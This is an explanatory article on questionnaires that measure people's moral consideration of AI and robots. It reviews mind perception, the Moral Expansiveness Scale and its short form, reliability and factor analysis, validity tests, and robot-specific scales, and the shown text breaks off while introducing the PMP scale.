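# Scales that measure moral consideration of AI and robots, and how valid they are

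## What the scales try to measure and how a scale is tested

A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Nearly everyone thinks a toddler is a moral patient and a dinner plate is not, but robots and AI systems are harder to classify. Psychologists use questionnaires to find out how people classify them. In a typical study, a respondent reads about an entity and answers several questions, called items, on a numbered scale. The researcher averages the answers into a score. A set of items meant to measure one attitude is also called a scale, and that attitude is the construct. The target is the entity the items ask about, such as "robots", "sentient AI" or ChatGPT.

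Most scales in this field try to measure moral consideration, the weight that a person gives to an entity's interests or treatment. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic works and used this deliberately broad term to cover debates about whether machines are moral patients, whether they should have rights and whether they belong in the moral circle. The works included five surveys that asked whether machines might warrant consideration in the future, and agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in wording, in nationality and in whom they recruited (students, online volunteers, members of the World Transhumanist Association), so no one can tell how much of that gap comes from people's attitudes and how much from the instruments.

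It is therefore unclear whether the scales measure one construct or several that are described in the same terms, and whether a score for an abstract target such as "robots" predicts how people judge and treat the systems they use.

### Moral consideration and its neighbours

The moral circle is the set of entities to which a person gives moral consideration. According to *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018), early researchers treated the circle as a simple boundary and asked respondents which entities belonged inside it. Later instruments allow degrees of concern, such as full concern for a sister, less for a chimpanzee and very little for a redwood. The Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) of 2016 measures moral expansiveness, which combines how many kinds of entity a person cares about with how much the person cares about them.

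The items differ a lot even within this family. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) lists six measures of moral inclusion. In one, respondents tick the entities they feel morally obligated to show concern for. In another, they say whether considerations of fairness apply to a group, and in a third, whether the group's values threaten their own well-being.

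A person can give an entity moral consideration without thinking that it matters for its own sake, as Harris and Anthis point out. Someone may object to kicking a robot dog because the kick would upset a child, or because kicking robot dogs may make people crueller. A scale that measures only whether people think the kick is wrong cannot separate these reasons from concern for the robot.

Mind perception is a separate concept: the set of mental capacities that people attribute to an entity. It is usually divided into experience and agency, following *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In that study, visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent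 liked more. Across 2,399 completed surveys, experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings, accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings, and agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought, accounted for 8%.

The two dimensions, experience and agency, correlated differently with moral judgments. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Reluctance to harm a character correlated .85 with its perceived experience and .26 with its perceived agency. The judgment that a character who had caused a death deserved punishment correlated .22 with experience and .82 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that people tie experience to moral patiency, the standing of a moral patient, and agency to moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Four studies whose abstract MindBlog (2017) reproduced instead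 found three components of mental life, which the researchers named body, heart and mind, each mixing some experience with some agency.

Moral consideration is closely related to perceived experience but does not follow it exactly, so it is worth measuring separately. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated AI systems, animals, people and objects on scales from 0 to 100. They gave ChatGPT about as much capacity for pleasure and pain as a rock, but somewhat more moral patiency. The AI rated highest for experience, a robot puppy called Jennie, scored about 17 on experience and 36 on moral patiency. Across the AI systems, perceived experience did predict moral patiency, with more than twice the effect of perceived agency. But a person can also believe that a machine has feelings and still give them less moral weight because the machine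 is not made of biological material, a bias called substratism. Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to nonhuman things, tends to increase the moral weight people give a machine.

Blaming an entity also doesn't show moral concern for it, as when people hold a car responsible for a crash. The same participants rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as high as a chimpanzee on moral agency, which covered how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible.

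Liking and trust are distinct from moral consideration in principle but harder to separate from it in data. A driver may trust a route planner without thinking it can be wronged, and a person who detests chatbots may still object to tormenting one that could suffer. But warm feelings tend to occur together. In the 2007 study, liking a character, wanting to make it happy and wanting to save it from destruction all correlated with both dimensions of mind. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for six styles of romantic attitude towards AI, measures AI trust and AI acceptance separately and reports how they correlate with those styles. A scale of moral consideration likewise needs evidence that it measures more than general warmth towards technology.

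### Differences between people and differences between entities

Suppose a respondent gives "robots" 40 out of 100. That rating could help show whether this person cares more about robots than other people do. Averaged with other respondents' ratings, it could also help show whether people care more about robots than about ants. A scale may work for one of these comparisons but not the other.

Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, collected judgments of moral concern from 836 people in four countries and measured how much of the variance was due to the judge, the target and the particular pairing of the two. All three contributed substantially, and the pairing explained as much as the judge or the target did separately. So some people rank a chatbot above a chicken and others do the reverse, and neither a person's overall generosity nor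 the average standing of chatbots predicts who will do which. A person's total score over many entities may therefore be a poor guide to their view of AI.

A scale can show a large, repeatable difference between entities and still give useless scores for individuals. If every respondent puts ChatGPT near the bottom and a toddler near the top, the gap between the two is reliable, but the scores barely distinguish one respondent from another. *The reliability paradox* describes this problem for laboratory tasks in cognitive psychology, where some of the most dependable effects rank people unreliably. This also matters for the evidence on agency and experience. Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character before analysing how the averages varied across the 13 characters. Their two dimensions therefore describe perceived differences between entities, and differences among the respondents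 could have another structure.

Ordinary rating scales can produce absurd rankings when separate groups of people rate separate acts, because each group tacitly sets its own standard for what a high number means. In *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026), the absurd rankings disappeared when the researchers gave respondents an explicit moral benchmark. A group that rates only chatbots and a group that rates only chickens may likewise produce averages that cannot be compared. Ladak and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each participant 13 entities drawn at random from a mixed list of 26.

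### Content and reliability

Content validity means that the items cover the whole construct and little else. The main AI example is the item "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?", one of two items in the measure of moral patiency that Ladak and colleagues used. Participants rated the self-driving Tesla higher in moral patiency than ChatGPT, though their ratings of the two did not reliably differ on capacity to feel. Perhaps they thought the car mattered more, but it seems at least as likely that some of them were thinking of the car as expensive property, or of its passengers. Items can also miss part of the construct. Ladak and colleagues cite a survey by Lima and colleagues in which most people weakly supported protecting AI from cruelty but rejected the other ten rights listed. A scale made up of only those ten would have found almost no moral consideration.

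Reliability is the extent to which scores are free of random error. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error. If a respondent's answers about insulting a chatbot depend on mood and on the luck of the phrasing, the error is large and the score will not rank people dependably. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, whose standardised form, as given in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, is

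$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $r$ is the average correlation between pairs of items. An alpha of 0 means that the items have nothing in common on average, and 1 means that they are interchangeable. Many researchers look for .70 or more. Ladak and colleagues report .88 for their two moral patiency items, which by the formula implies a correlation of about .79 between them. Their two questions on general familiarity with AI, one on using it and one on reading about it or watching it on screen, reached only .61, for a correlation of about .44.

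Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with the correlation between them, as *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* derives from the same formula. Twenty items with a modest average correlation of .30 give an alpha of .90. Near-duplicate items also raise alpha. For example, "It is wrong to hurt a robot" and "Hurting a robot is wrong" are bound to correlate, but the second item adds almost no information.

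A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures two unrelated things. People often take a high alpha as proof that a scale measures only one, and *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that did so based on alphas between .90 and .92. Consider a made-up AI scale with ten items about whether robots can feel and ten about whether robots should have rights. Items within each set correlate .60, but items from different sets do not correlate at all, so a person's view on feelings doesn't predict their view on rights. Of the 190 pairs of items, 90 fall within a set and 100 fall between sets, so the average correlation is 90 × .60 / 190, or about .28. With $k = 20$, the formula then gives an alpha of .89, which looks excellent.

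*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that items measuring a single trait must correlate with one another, but that correlation alone doesn't show they measure a single trait. According to *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, alpha is a lower bound on reliability, close to the true value when there is one factor, but it can be well below it when there are several. (The total score on the made-up scale would have a reliability of about .94.) The same article recommends first finding the subsets of items, by factor analysis or a related method, and then computing alpha for each.

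### Reading a factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. They attribute each group to a factor, an unobserved dimension that would explain the correlations among its items. Exploratory factor analysis is used to estimate the number of factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor, then check how well that model reproduces the data.

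The results table usually has a row for each item and a column for each factor, and the numbers in the cells are loadings. A loading is the effect of the factor on the item. In a standardised model with one factor, it equals the correlation between the two, and its square is the share of the variance in answers that the factor explains, so a loading of .80 means 64% and one of .30 means 9%. If an AI scale has one factor for feelings and one for rights, and the item "Robots should have legal protection" loads .08 on feelings and .80 on rights, the item clearly measures rights. An item that loads .45 on one and .50 on the other has a cross-loading, and it is unclear which factor it measures. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a scale of how carefully people check and question AI output, dropped two items because of cross-loadings.

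The fit indices listed below the loadings include RMSEA = .04 and TLI = .98 for the final 13 items of that scale. Both are calculated from chi-square, which measures how far the observed data are from what the model implies. Chi-square alone is of little help in large samples. Kenny (2024) notes in *Measuring Model Fit* that it is almost always statistically significant with 400 or more respondents. RMSEA and TLI adjust it in different ways.

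The TLI, or Tucker–Lewis index, compares the researcher's model with a null model in which no item correlates with any other. A value of 0 means the model fits no better than the null model, and 1 is the top of the scale. Researchers usually treat values below .90 as poor, .90 to .95 as marginal and higher values as good. The RMSEA, or root mean square error of approximation, measures misfit, so smaller values are better. It spreads the misfit over the model's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted the model, and accounts for sample size. Common benchmarks are .01 for excellent, .05 for good and .08 for mediocre, and some analysts call a model poor at .10. The RMSEA can be misleading for very small models, which is a concern with short scales. Kenny gives the example of a model with one degree of freedom and 70 respondents, where a non-significant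 chi-square of 2.098 still yields an RMSEA of .126.

A model can fit well and still be wrong, because other models may fit equally well and because removing awkward items usually improves the fit. Trying the model on a new sample is a better test. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) found two factors in people's sense of companionship with AI, then tested that structure on 249 other users. The two factors correlated .77. Merging them into one made the fit much worse (chi-square rose by 257 for one degree of freedom), so two factors describe the data better. Yet factors that correlate .77 share about 59% of their variance, and a person who scores high on one will usually score high on the other. A statistician may therefore count several constructs where somebody who only wants to know which respondents care could treat them as almost one.

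Ladak and colleagues made the corresponding check on their eight items about mind and morality. A model with four constructs (agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency) fitted well, but models with one or two did not. However, participants rated plates and toddlers as well as chatbots, and the structure might be different among people who rate only chatbots.

### Checks against other measures, behaviour and groups

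Factor analysis shows how items relate to one another, but it cannot show that they measure the intended construct. To test that, researchers compare the scale with other measures. Convergent validity requires a high correlation with measures of the same construct, so people who score high on one scale of moral consideration for robots should generally score high on another. Discriminant validity requires lower correlations with measures of different constructs. A moral consideration scale would fail this test if it correlated as strongly with trust in AI as with other moral consideration scales.

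Random error makes both comparisons harder, because it shrinks correlations. Two scales may look distinct only because both are noisy. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

$$r'_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between scales $x$ and $y$, $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities, and $r'_{xy}$ is the corrected correlation. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example in which an observed correlation of .50, with reliabilities of .80 and .70, becomes .67. The formula also implies a maximum expected value for the observed correlation. If one takes alpha as the reliability, measures with the .88 and .61 reported by Ladak and colleagues could not be expected to correlate above about .73, even if they measured the same construct.

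The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. In a simulation modelled on laboratory tasks, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* set the true correlation at .80 and got corrected values from .38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. A corrected correlation close to 1 between two AI scales suggests that they may measure the same thing, but does not prove it. The evidence is weaker when the scales are short or the sample is small.

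A scale has predictive validity if its scores predict a judgment or action that the construct should influence, such as whether a person refuses to torment a companion robot when told to. Agreement with other questionnaires is not enough. Crimston and colleagues report that MES scores predicted volunteering and stated willingness to donate money or a kidney, beyond what measures such as empathy and moral identity predicted. None of these outcomes involved helping a machine, and people who say they would donate a kidney may not do so.

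The remaining test, measurement invariance, checks whether items work the same way in the groups or years being compared. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes the three levels that researchers usually check. Configural invariance requires the same factors, measured by the same items, in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. An item's intercept is the expected answer from a person who is average on the factor. Without scalar invariance, two groups with the same underlying attitude can have different average scores.

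*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that tests of invariance were rare and badly reported, and that violations were frequent. This is an obvious concern for scales that measure attitudes to AI, because AI itself keeps changing. A respondent who read "AI" in 2021 may have pictured a film robot, and the same respondent in 2026 may picture a chatbot. That shift could change how people answer "AI deserves respect", and so move the average score, even if their moral consideration of AI has stayed the same.

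## Moral circle scales and the place of AI on them

The oldest scales in this field cover many kinds of entity at once. Respondents judge each entry on a list that might range from relatives to plants, and researchers add up the judgments. Researchers can add a robot or a chatbot to the list and compare its score with those of chickens and coral reefs. The value of that comparison depends on how respondents make the judgments and on whether the attitudes behind their other judgments apply much to machines.

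### Ticking entities in or out

In the simplest format, respondents divide a list into entities that deserve moral concern and entities that don't. Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, showed in three studies that participants who decided which entities to exclude ended up with larger moral circles than participants who decided which to include. Those who excluded entities also went on to rate various human out-groups as more worthy of moral treatment, and the size of their circles statistically accounted for this.

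A plausible explanation is that people mark only the entries they feel sure about. The others stay where they started, which is outside the circle when the task is to include entries and inside it when the task is to exclude them. If so, the effect should be larger for AI than for most entries. Suppose that 20 of 100 respondents are sure a robot deserves concern, 50 are sure it doesn't and 30 have never thought about it. The robot would then be in 20% of circles when the task is to include and 50% when the task is to exclude. The results for a baby or a dinner plate would be nearly the same in both tasks, because few people are unsure about either.

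Other small changes to the task have similar effects. Crimston and colleagues describe a later experiment by Laham in which people who had to name 3 entities worthy of moral concern reported larger circles than people who had the harder task of naming 15. In another study, respondents who compared animals with humans showed wider moral concern than those who compared humans with animals. The percentage of people who "include" robots is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the instructions.

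Researchers have kept using the tick-list and have added to it. Pauketat's examples of entities to list include a robot and a whole brain emulation (a simulation of a person's brain in software), alongside food animals, a baby and a brain-dead person. But a tick doesn't show how much moral consideration someone gives an entity. Someone who would mildly disapprove of kicking a robot and someone who would risk a beating to protect one would both tick the same box.

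### How the Moral Expansiveness Scale works

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, built the MES from a list of 30 entities in 10 categories of three:

- family and friends, such as a partner or spouse
- the in-group, such as a co-worker
- the out-group, such as a foreign citizen
- revered people, such as a charity worker
- stigmatised people, such as a refugee
- villains, such as a murderer
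- high-sentience animals (chimpanzee, dolphin, cow)
- low-sentience animals (chicken, fish, bee)
- plants, such as a rose bush
- the environment, such as a coral reef

There are no machines on it.

Respondents place each entity in one of four categories. The inner circle (3 points) is for entities that deserve the highest concern. The respondent has an obligation to ensure their welfare and feels personally responsible for it. The outer circle (2 points) is for entities that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes (1 point) are for entities that deserve minimal concern, with no obligation. Entities outside the boundary (0 points) are defined as those for whose treatment concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". Total scores range from 0 to 90.

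The boundaries therefore combine concern for an entity with a personal duty towards it. Crimston and colleagues did this deliberately, because they thought that moral inclusion means little unless a person accepts some sacrifice for it. With AI, people could easily feel the concern without the duty. A person might think it wrong to torment a chatbot but regard its welfare as the developer's responsibility, and none of the four boundaries quite fits that view.

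People with very different moral circles can get the same total. A respondent who puts every human except the villains in the inner circle and everything else outside would score 45 (15 entities at 3 points each). Another who puts family, friends and all the animals, plants and landscapes in the inner circle and the rest of humanity outside would also score 45. Both are extreme cases, but their scores would look average because the mean in the first study was 44.21.

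### The six validation studies

The 2016 paper by Crimston and colleagues reports six studies. The participants in the first five were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, and those in the sixth were psychology students at an Australian university.

| Study | People analysed | Mean MES (standard deviation) | Outcome | Correlation with MES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
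| 1 | 117 | 44.21 (12.30) | none | – |
| 2 | 119 | 54.13 (13.00) | putting people abroad before national interests | .42 |
| | | | putting animals and the environment before national interests | .44 |
| | | | donating a kidney | .25 |
| | | | donating money to help animals and nature | .35 |
| 3 | 289 | 44.92 (13.12) | dying to save others | .25 |
| 4 | 91 | 44.12 (14.41) | dying to save others | .27 |
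| 5 | 87 | 46.40 (13.48) | dying to save others | .23 |
| 6 | 89 | 48.20 (11.55) | joining a letter-writing campaign | .29 |

In Study 1 the MES had a reliability (alpha) of .92. Scores had no significant relation to age, gender, religiosity or political conservatism. In Study 2 the MES correlated .36 with universalism, a set of values that includes equality and protecting the environment, and −.24 to −.31 with moral concern for loyalty, authority and purity. It also explained 3 to 8 percentage points more of the variance in each of the four outcomes than demographics and the other moral measures did alone.

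The mean in Study 2 was almost 10 points higher than in Study 1, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between samples of that size, and both groups came from the same website and read the same instructions. Whatever its cause, the gap is a reason to be cautious when comparing average scores from different studies.

Studies 3 to 5 used a scenario in which a dictator will wipe out a group unless someone volunteers to die instead. For each of eight groups, including people from the respondent's home town, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and redwood trees, participants said how many would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. In Study 3, the MES correlated with willingness to die for seven of the eight groups, from .17 for the home town to .24 for people from Africa. The correlation for ants, .11, was borderline. Measures such as empathy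 predicted sacrifice for humans but hardly at all for nature. The MES explained 2% of the variance in overall willingness beyond what 17 other predictors explained.

Study 4 compared the MES with mind perception. Participants rated how much fear and pain each of the 30 entities could feel, and those who gave higher ratings on average were only somewhat more likely to score high on the MES (*r* = .30). The .85 that Gray and colleagues found was much higher, but it described differences between characters rather than between people. The MES predicted self-sacrifice, but the fear and pain ratings didn't (*r* = .06). In Study 5, the MES still predicted self-sacrifice after controlling for how warm the entities seemed and how socially responsible the participants were, though the result was barely significant (*p* = .047).

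Only Study 6 measured behavior. After completing the questionnaire, the students could leave, or stay, unpaid, and write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. With the other predictors held constant, each extra MES point raised the odds of writing by 6%, which makes the odds about twice as high for someone one standard deviation above the mean as for someone at the mean. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.11. It is encouraging that the scale predicted real effort, but this is one result from 89 students. The total score may also have predicted writing for Tommy partly because it includes a rating of chimpanzees, an advantage it would not have in predicting behavior toward a chatbot.

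Crimston and colleagues also excluded respondents who scored villains above family or the in-group, because they judged that these respondents weren't engaging with the task. This is a reasonable way to catch careless answers, but a similar rule for AI, such as excluding anyone who places a chatbot above a foreign citizen, would remove some of the people a study of AI should include.

### What happened to the objects

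The first version of the MES had an eleventh category, for objects such as rocks. Crimston and colleagues explain in a footnote that they dropped it because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects and the category's alpha was only .54.

The alpha is the weaker of the two reasons. Rearranging the formula for standardised alpha gives the average correlation between items that a given alpha implies:

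$$r = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

If the objects category had three entries like the others, its alpha of .54 implies an average correlation of about .28 between them. This is poor, but the category for revered people was kept with an alpha of .61, which implies an average correlation of about .34. The participants' confusion is a stronger reason for dropping objects, because a person who has never considered whether a rock has moral standing has no attitude for the item to measure.

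Adding AI to the scale may raise the same difficulty. Many respondents presumably think of a chatbot as an object and would place it outside the boundary, which scores 0. People who have thought hard about AI and concluded that it has no interests would do the same. The wording of the boundary encourages this because it covers both having no concern for something and thinking that such concern makes no sense. A separate "I don't know" or "the question makes no sense" option would at least show how many zeros are considered judgments.

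A zero may also be misread as a belief that the target has no feelings. Villains (murderers, terrorists and child molesters) had the lowest average of any category, 1.10 out of 9, although presumably almost everyone thinks they can feel pain. Crimston and colleagues suggest that respondents may see them as deserving punishment. Some people may likewise put AI outside the moral circle because they resent or fear it, and a low score would then reflect hostility more than a belief that AI has no feelings.

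Adding AI entries might also barely change total scores. Nearly everyone put family and friends in the inner circle (an average of 8.90 out of 9), and that category correlated only .15 with the total, even though it is part of the total. Three AI entries that almost everyone places outside the moral boundary would be just as uninformative. They would raise the maximum score from 90 to 99 but leave most people's scores unchanged.

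### Is the total one dimension?

A single total score makes sense if people who care more about one kind of entity generally care more about the others. The correlations between categories in Study 1 support this only in part. Concern for the out-group correlated .15 with concern for the environment, so how much people care about foreigners and political opponents explains about 2% of the variance in how much they care about reefs and forests. Concern for villains correlated .02 with concern for plants and −.13 with concern for the environment.

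Those are among the lowest figures, but the full set has a clear pattern. Excluding villains, and family and friends, where there is almost no variation, the four remaining human categories correlate .64 with one another on average. The four categories of animals, plants and environment also correlate .64 on average, but the average correlation between a human and a nonhuman category is .30. Adding up the four human and the four nonhuman categories separately, with equal weights, gives two subtotals that correlate about .41, or roughly .47 after correcting for random error. So there does seem to be some general tendency to care widely, but most of the variation in people's concern for nature is separate from the variation in their concern for other humans. With 117 respondents, the individual correlations are imprecise (the .15 could plausibly be anything from about −.03 to .32), but sampling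 error is unlikely to explain a pattern this regular.

The alpha of .92 is consistent with this. By the formula above, 30 items reach that alpha with an average correlation of .92 / (30 − 29 × .92), or about .28. The made-up AI scale that measured two unrelated things had the same average correlation.

*Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021) separated respondents who gave more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to marginalised or stigmatised humans ("tree-huggers") from those who did the reverse ("human-lovers"). Across three studies with 985 participants, more than a third valued nature over human out-groups. The two types had the same total moral concern, but tree-huggers attributed relatively more mental capacities to animals and relatively fewer to out-group members.

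Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, looked for the same split in existing surveys of 7,443 students and of 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. At least 25% valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. The two kinds of concern are partly independent, and the surveys gave no consistent evidence that concern for nature comes at the expense of concern for people. This fits the positive correlations in the MES.

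AI is hard to place on either side of this split. A chatbot talks like a person but isn't one, and it isn't part of nature either. Tree-huggers who readily see minds in animals might also see them in machines, or they might care about nature because nobody manufactured it. An MES total can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### The short form

Sorting 30 entities takes time, so Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the list to ten and called the result the MESx. They ran a separate factor analysis on each category, using answers from 143 people, and kept the entity with the highest loading. For example, a dolphin represents high-sentience animals and a murderer represents villains. This procedure identifies the best representative of each category, but it can't show whether the ten categories belong together, because no analysis included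 more than one of them.

In that sample, alpha was .84 for the short form and .94 for all 30 entities. Both figures imply an average correlation of about .34 between items, so the short form's alpha is lower because it has fewer items, not because its items are worse. The two totals correlated at .984, but Crimston and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is inflated because both totals include the same ten answers.

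A fairer comparison randomly assigned 518 other people to one version or the other. The MESx correlated .36 to .38 with universalism, identification with all humanity and connectedness to nature, compared with .45 to .47 for the full scale. The MESx also correlated less with putting humanitarian causes abroad before national interests (.19, compared with .31). None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 260 people in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences of this size. Shortening the list probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

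In a further study, 584 people completed the MESx, and 307 of them provided usable answers again five weeks later. The two scores correlated at .61. Few people change their moral outlook in five weeks, so either the scores contain a good deal of random error or the answers depend on circumstances. MESx scores had almost no correlation with extraversion, emotional stability or self-esteem. This is a fairly easy test of discriminant validity to pass, because there was little reason to expect extraverts, for example, to have wider moral circles.

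Reliability was lower in later use. Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, gave the MESx to 197 Americans and 288 Australian students. Alpha was .76 in Australia and .58 in the United States, which implies average correlations between items of about .24 and .12. At .12, the ten answers are so weakly related that their sum hardly measures a single attitude. The scores also correlated about −.15 with economic conservatism in both countries, although the 2018 paper had presented independence from politics as an advantage of the short form.

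In one experiment in the same article, participants who saw the Earth from near space in virtual reality reported greater moral expansiveness than a control group, which suggests that circumstances do affect the answers. For another experiment, Song and colleagues adapted the full list of 30 entities. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much moral concern they *felt* for each one, and the instructions no longer stressed obligation and responsibility. Alpha was .95 among 167 students. This format may suit AI better than the original boundaries, since a person can feel sorry for a battered robot dog without accepting any duty towards it. For the same reason, it might place AI higher, so a researcher who found more concern for robots with this version than with the original MES could not conclude that attitudes had changed.

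### Where AI lands, and what a ranking leaves out

Several researchers have put AI on such lists. The tick-list includes robots and brain emulations, a 12-item MES includes AI items, and Ladak and colleagues included AI systems in a mixed list of 26 entities. The AI systems on that mixed list came out low, but their ratings varied widely, as the gap between ChatGPT and the robot puppy Jennie shows. AI's place in the order therefore depends a great deal on which system the researcher picks.

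The choice of entries also affects how human groups score. In the comparison of the two MES versions, marginalised people came fourth of ten categories on the full scale, with an average of 1.79 out of 3. On the short form, where a person with an intellectual disability was the only entry for that category, it came second, with 2.21. The results for AI would probably differ by more than that between a list that represented it with a robot puppy and one that used a spam filter.

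Some instruments build the order into the question. Han and Graham, in *Going in, moral, circles*, used a single item from earlier work by Waytz and colleagues that asks respondents to choose the outer limit of their moral circle from 16 steps. The first step is the immediate family, step 9 is people on all continents, step 14 is all living things in the universe, step 15 adds inert natural things such as rocks, and step 16 is all things in existence. The item is quick, but it assumes that everyone's concern spreads outwards in the same order. It can't represent Rottman's tree-huggers, who put ecosystems before some humans, or a person who cares about a companion chatbot but not about rocks. AI is first included at step 16, so this person has to claim concern for everything that exists or leave the chatbot out.

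A full ranking lets each respondent put the entities in any order, but it discards the distances between them. One person might rate a toddler 100, a dog 90 and a chatbot 80, while another might rate them 100, 20 and 1. Their rankings would be identical, though the first person is close to treating the chatbot as an equal and the second hardly cares about it. Rankings of averages have the same fault. In Study 1 of the MES, revered people ranked third with 5.39 points and stigmatised people fourth with 5.35, a trivial difference. Plants and villains were also one rank apart, at ninth and tenth, but the difference between their scores of 2.52 and 1.10 was large.

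Ranks also depend on one another, since moving one entity up pushes another down. Among ten entities whose ranks vary equally across people, the average correlation between entities must be −1/9, or about −.11, whatever people think. A general tendency to care about everything can't appear in such data, so ranks can't be used to test whether the moral circle has one dimension. Their advantage over ratings is that they remove the difference between people who give high numbers to everything and people who rarely go above 50. A ranking may well be the better tool for finding out whether someone would put a chatbot before a chicken.

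AI's rank on a moral circle scale is a poor measure of changes in how much people care about AI. If concern for AI and for animals grew by the same amount, AI would keep its rank. If people came to care less about chickens, AI could rise a place without anyone caring more about it.

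## Scales written for robots and AI

Unlike moral circle scales, which repeat one question for many entities, scales written for robots and AI contain many questions about machines alone. Some of these questions wouldn't apply to animals, such as whether a robot should have a say in its own software updates. The answers can show which kinds of treatment a person objects to, but not whether the person cares more about robots than about animals.

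Researchers who study people's reactions to robots usually write their own items. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,464 papers from two robotics conferences. Of the 889 that used scales, 815 used scales that the researchers had made up or altered and had not validated. To make better scales easier to find, Saad and colleagues built an online database of 53 scales. At least two trained raters checked the publication behind each scale against 13 criteria, such as whether it defines the construct and whether it gives a loading for every item. Each scale's rating is the percentage of criteria met.

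The Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database lists four scales under morality. The Moral Concern for Robots Scale (MCRS) and the Perceived Moral Patiency scale (PMP) are aimed most directly at moral consideration. The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale covers the rights, responsibilities and abilities that robots may have. The Perceived Moral Agency scale (PMA) concerns a machine's capacity to act morally.

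| Scale | Final items | Rating | Criteria missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMP (2023) | 18 | 92% | loadings for all items |
| PMA (2019) | 10 | 85% | ten respondents per initial item; loadings for all items |
| Robot Rights and Responsibilities (2024) | 30 | 85% | items match the definition; ten respondents per initial item |
| MCRS (2019) | not listed | 38% | eight, including a definition, a list of items and a test of the factor structure |

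Small gaps between these ratings mean little. One criterion is worth about 8 percentage points, and when Saad and colleagues checked a subset of the scales, the raters had agreed on 85% of their judgments, leaving about two disagreements per scale before discussion. The criteria also concern what a publication reports, so a scale gets the point for validity if its developers describe a validity test, whatever the test found. Saad and colleagues advise against choosing a scale by its rating alone, because the best-rated one may have been written for another purpose.

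### The Moral Concern for Robots Scale

Nomura, Kanda and Yamada (2019) introduced the scale in *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, using an online survey of 200 people. The scale measures whether respondents believe that a robot has moral standing, deserves moral care and merits protection. The researchers reported concurrent validity (agreement with other measures taken at the same time) and predictive validity, because scores predicted whether people intended to help others. The raters cited in the HRI Scale Database's *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* found no definition of moral concern in the paper. It is only two pages long, which probably explains much of their low rating.

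In a later experiment, *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), participants answered a modified MCRS after working on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The researchers had reworded every item to begin with "I would" and reversed the scoring of those that originally began with "I wouldn't". The modified scale had 30 items, 12 of them reverse-scored. So the original items were first-person statements about what the respondent would or wouldn't do, want or feel, and few of them can have been general claims about what robots deserve.

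This phrasing makes the evidence for predictive validity weaker than it sounds. If the prosocial intentions concerned robots, the scale and the outcome measured much the same thing. People who have just agreed with statements about what they would do for a robot will tend to report matching intentions a few minutes later, if only to be consistent.

The rewording also makes the two versions hard to compare, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If agreement always signalled concern in the original, as the researchers' scoring suggests, a person who fully agreed with every item would get the highest possible score. On the reworded version, with answers from 1 to 7, the same person would get 7 on 18 items and 1 on the other 12, an average of 4.6. The reworded version is better at preventing habitual agreement from being counted as moral concern, but a lower average on it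 would not show that people care less about a robot they have met than about one they have only imagined.

### From stories about robots to the PMP

The PMP grew out of *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021), which argued that researchers had mostly decided in advance which kinds of treatment should matter for a robot, usually based on what matters for humans. Banks wanted to find out what people would come up with themselves, so she asked 442 Americans for stories in an online survey.

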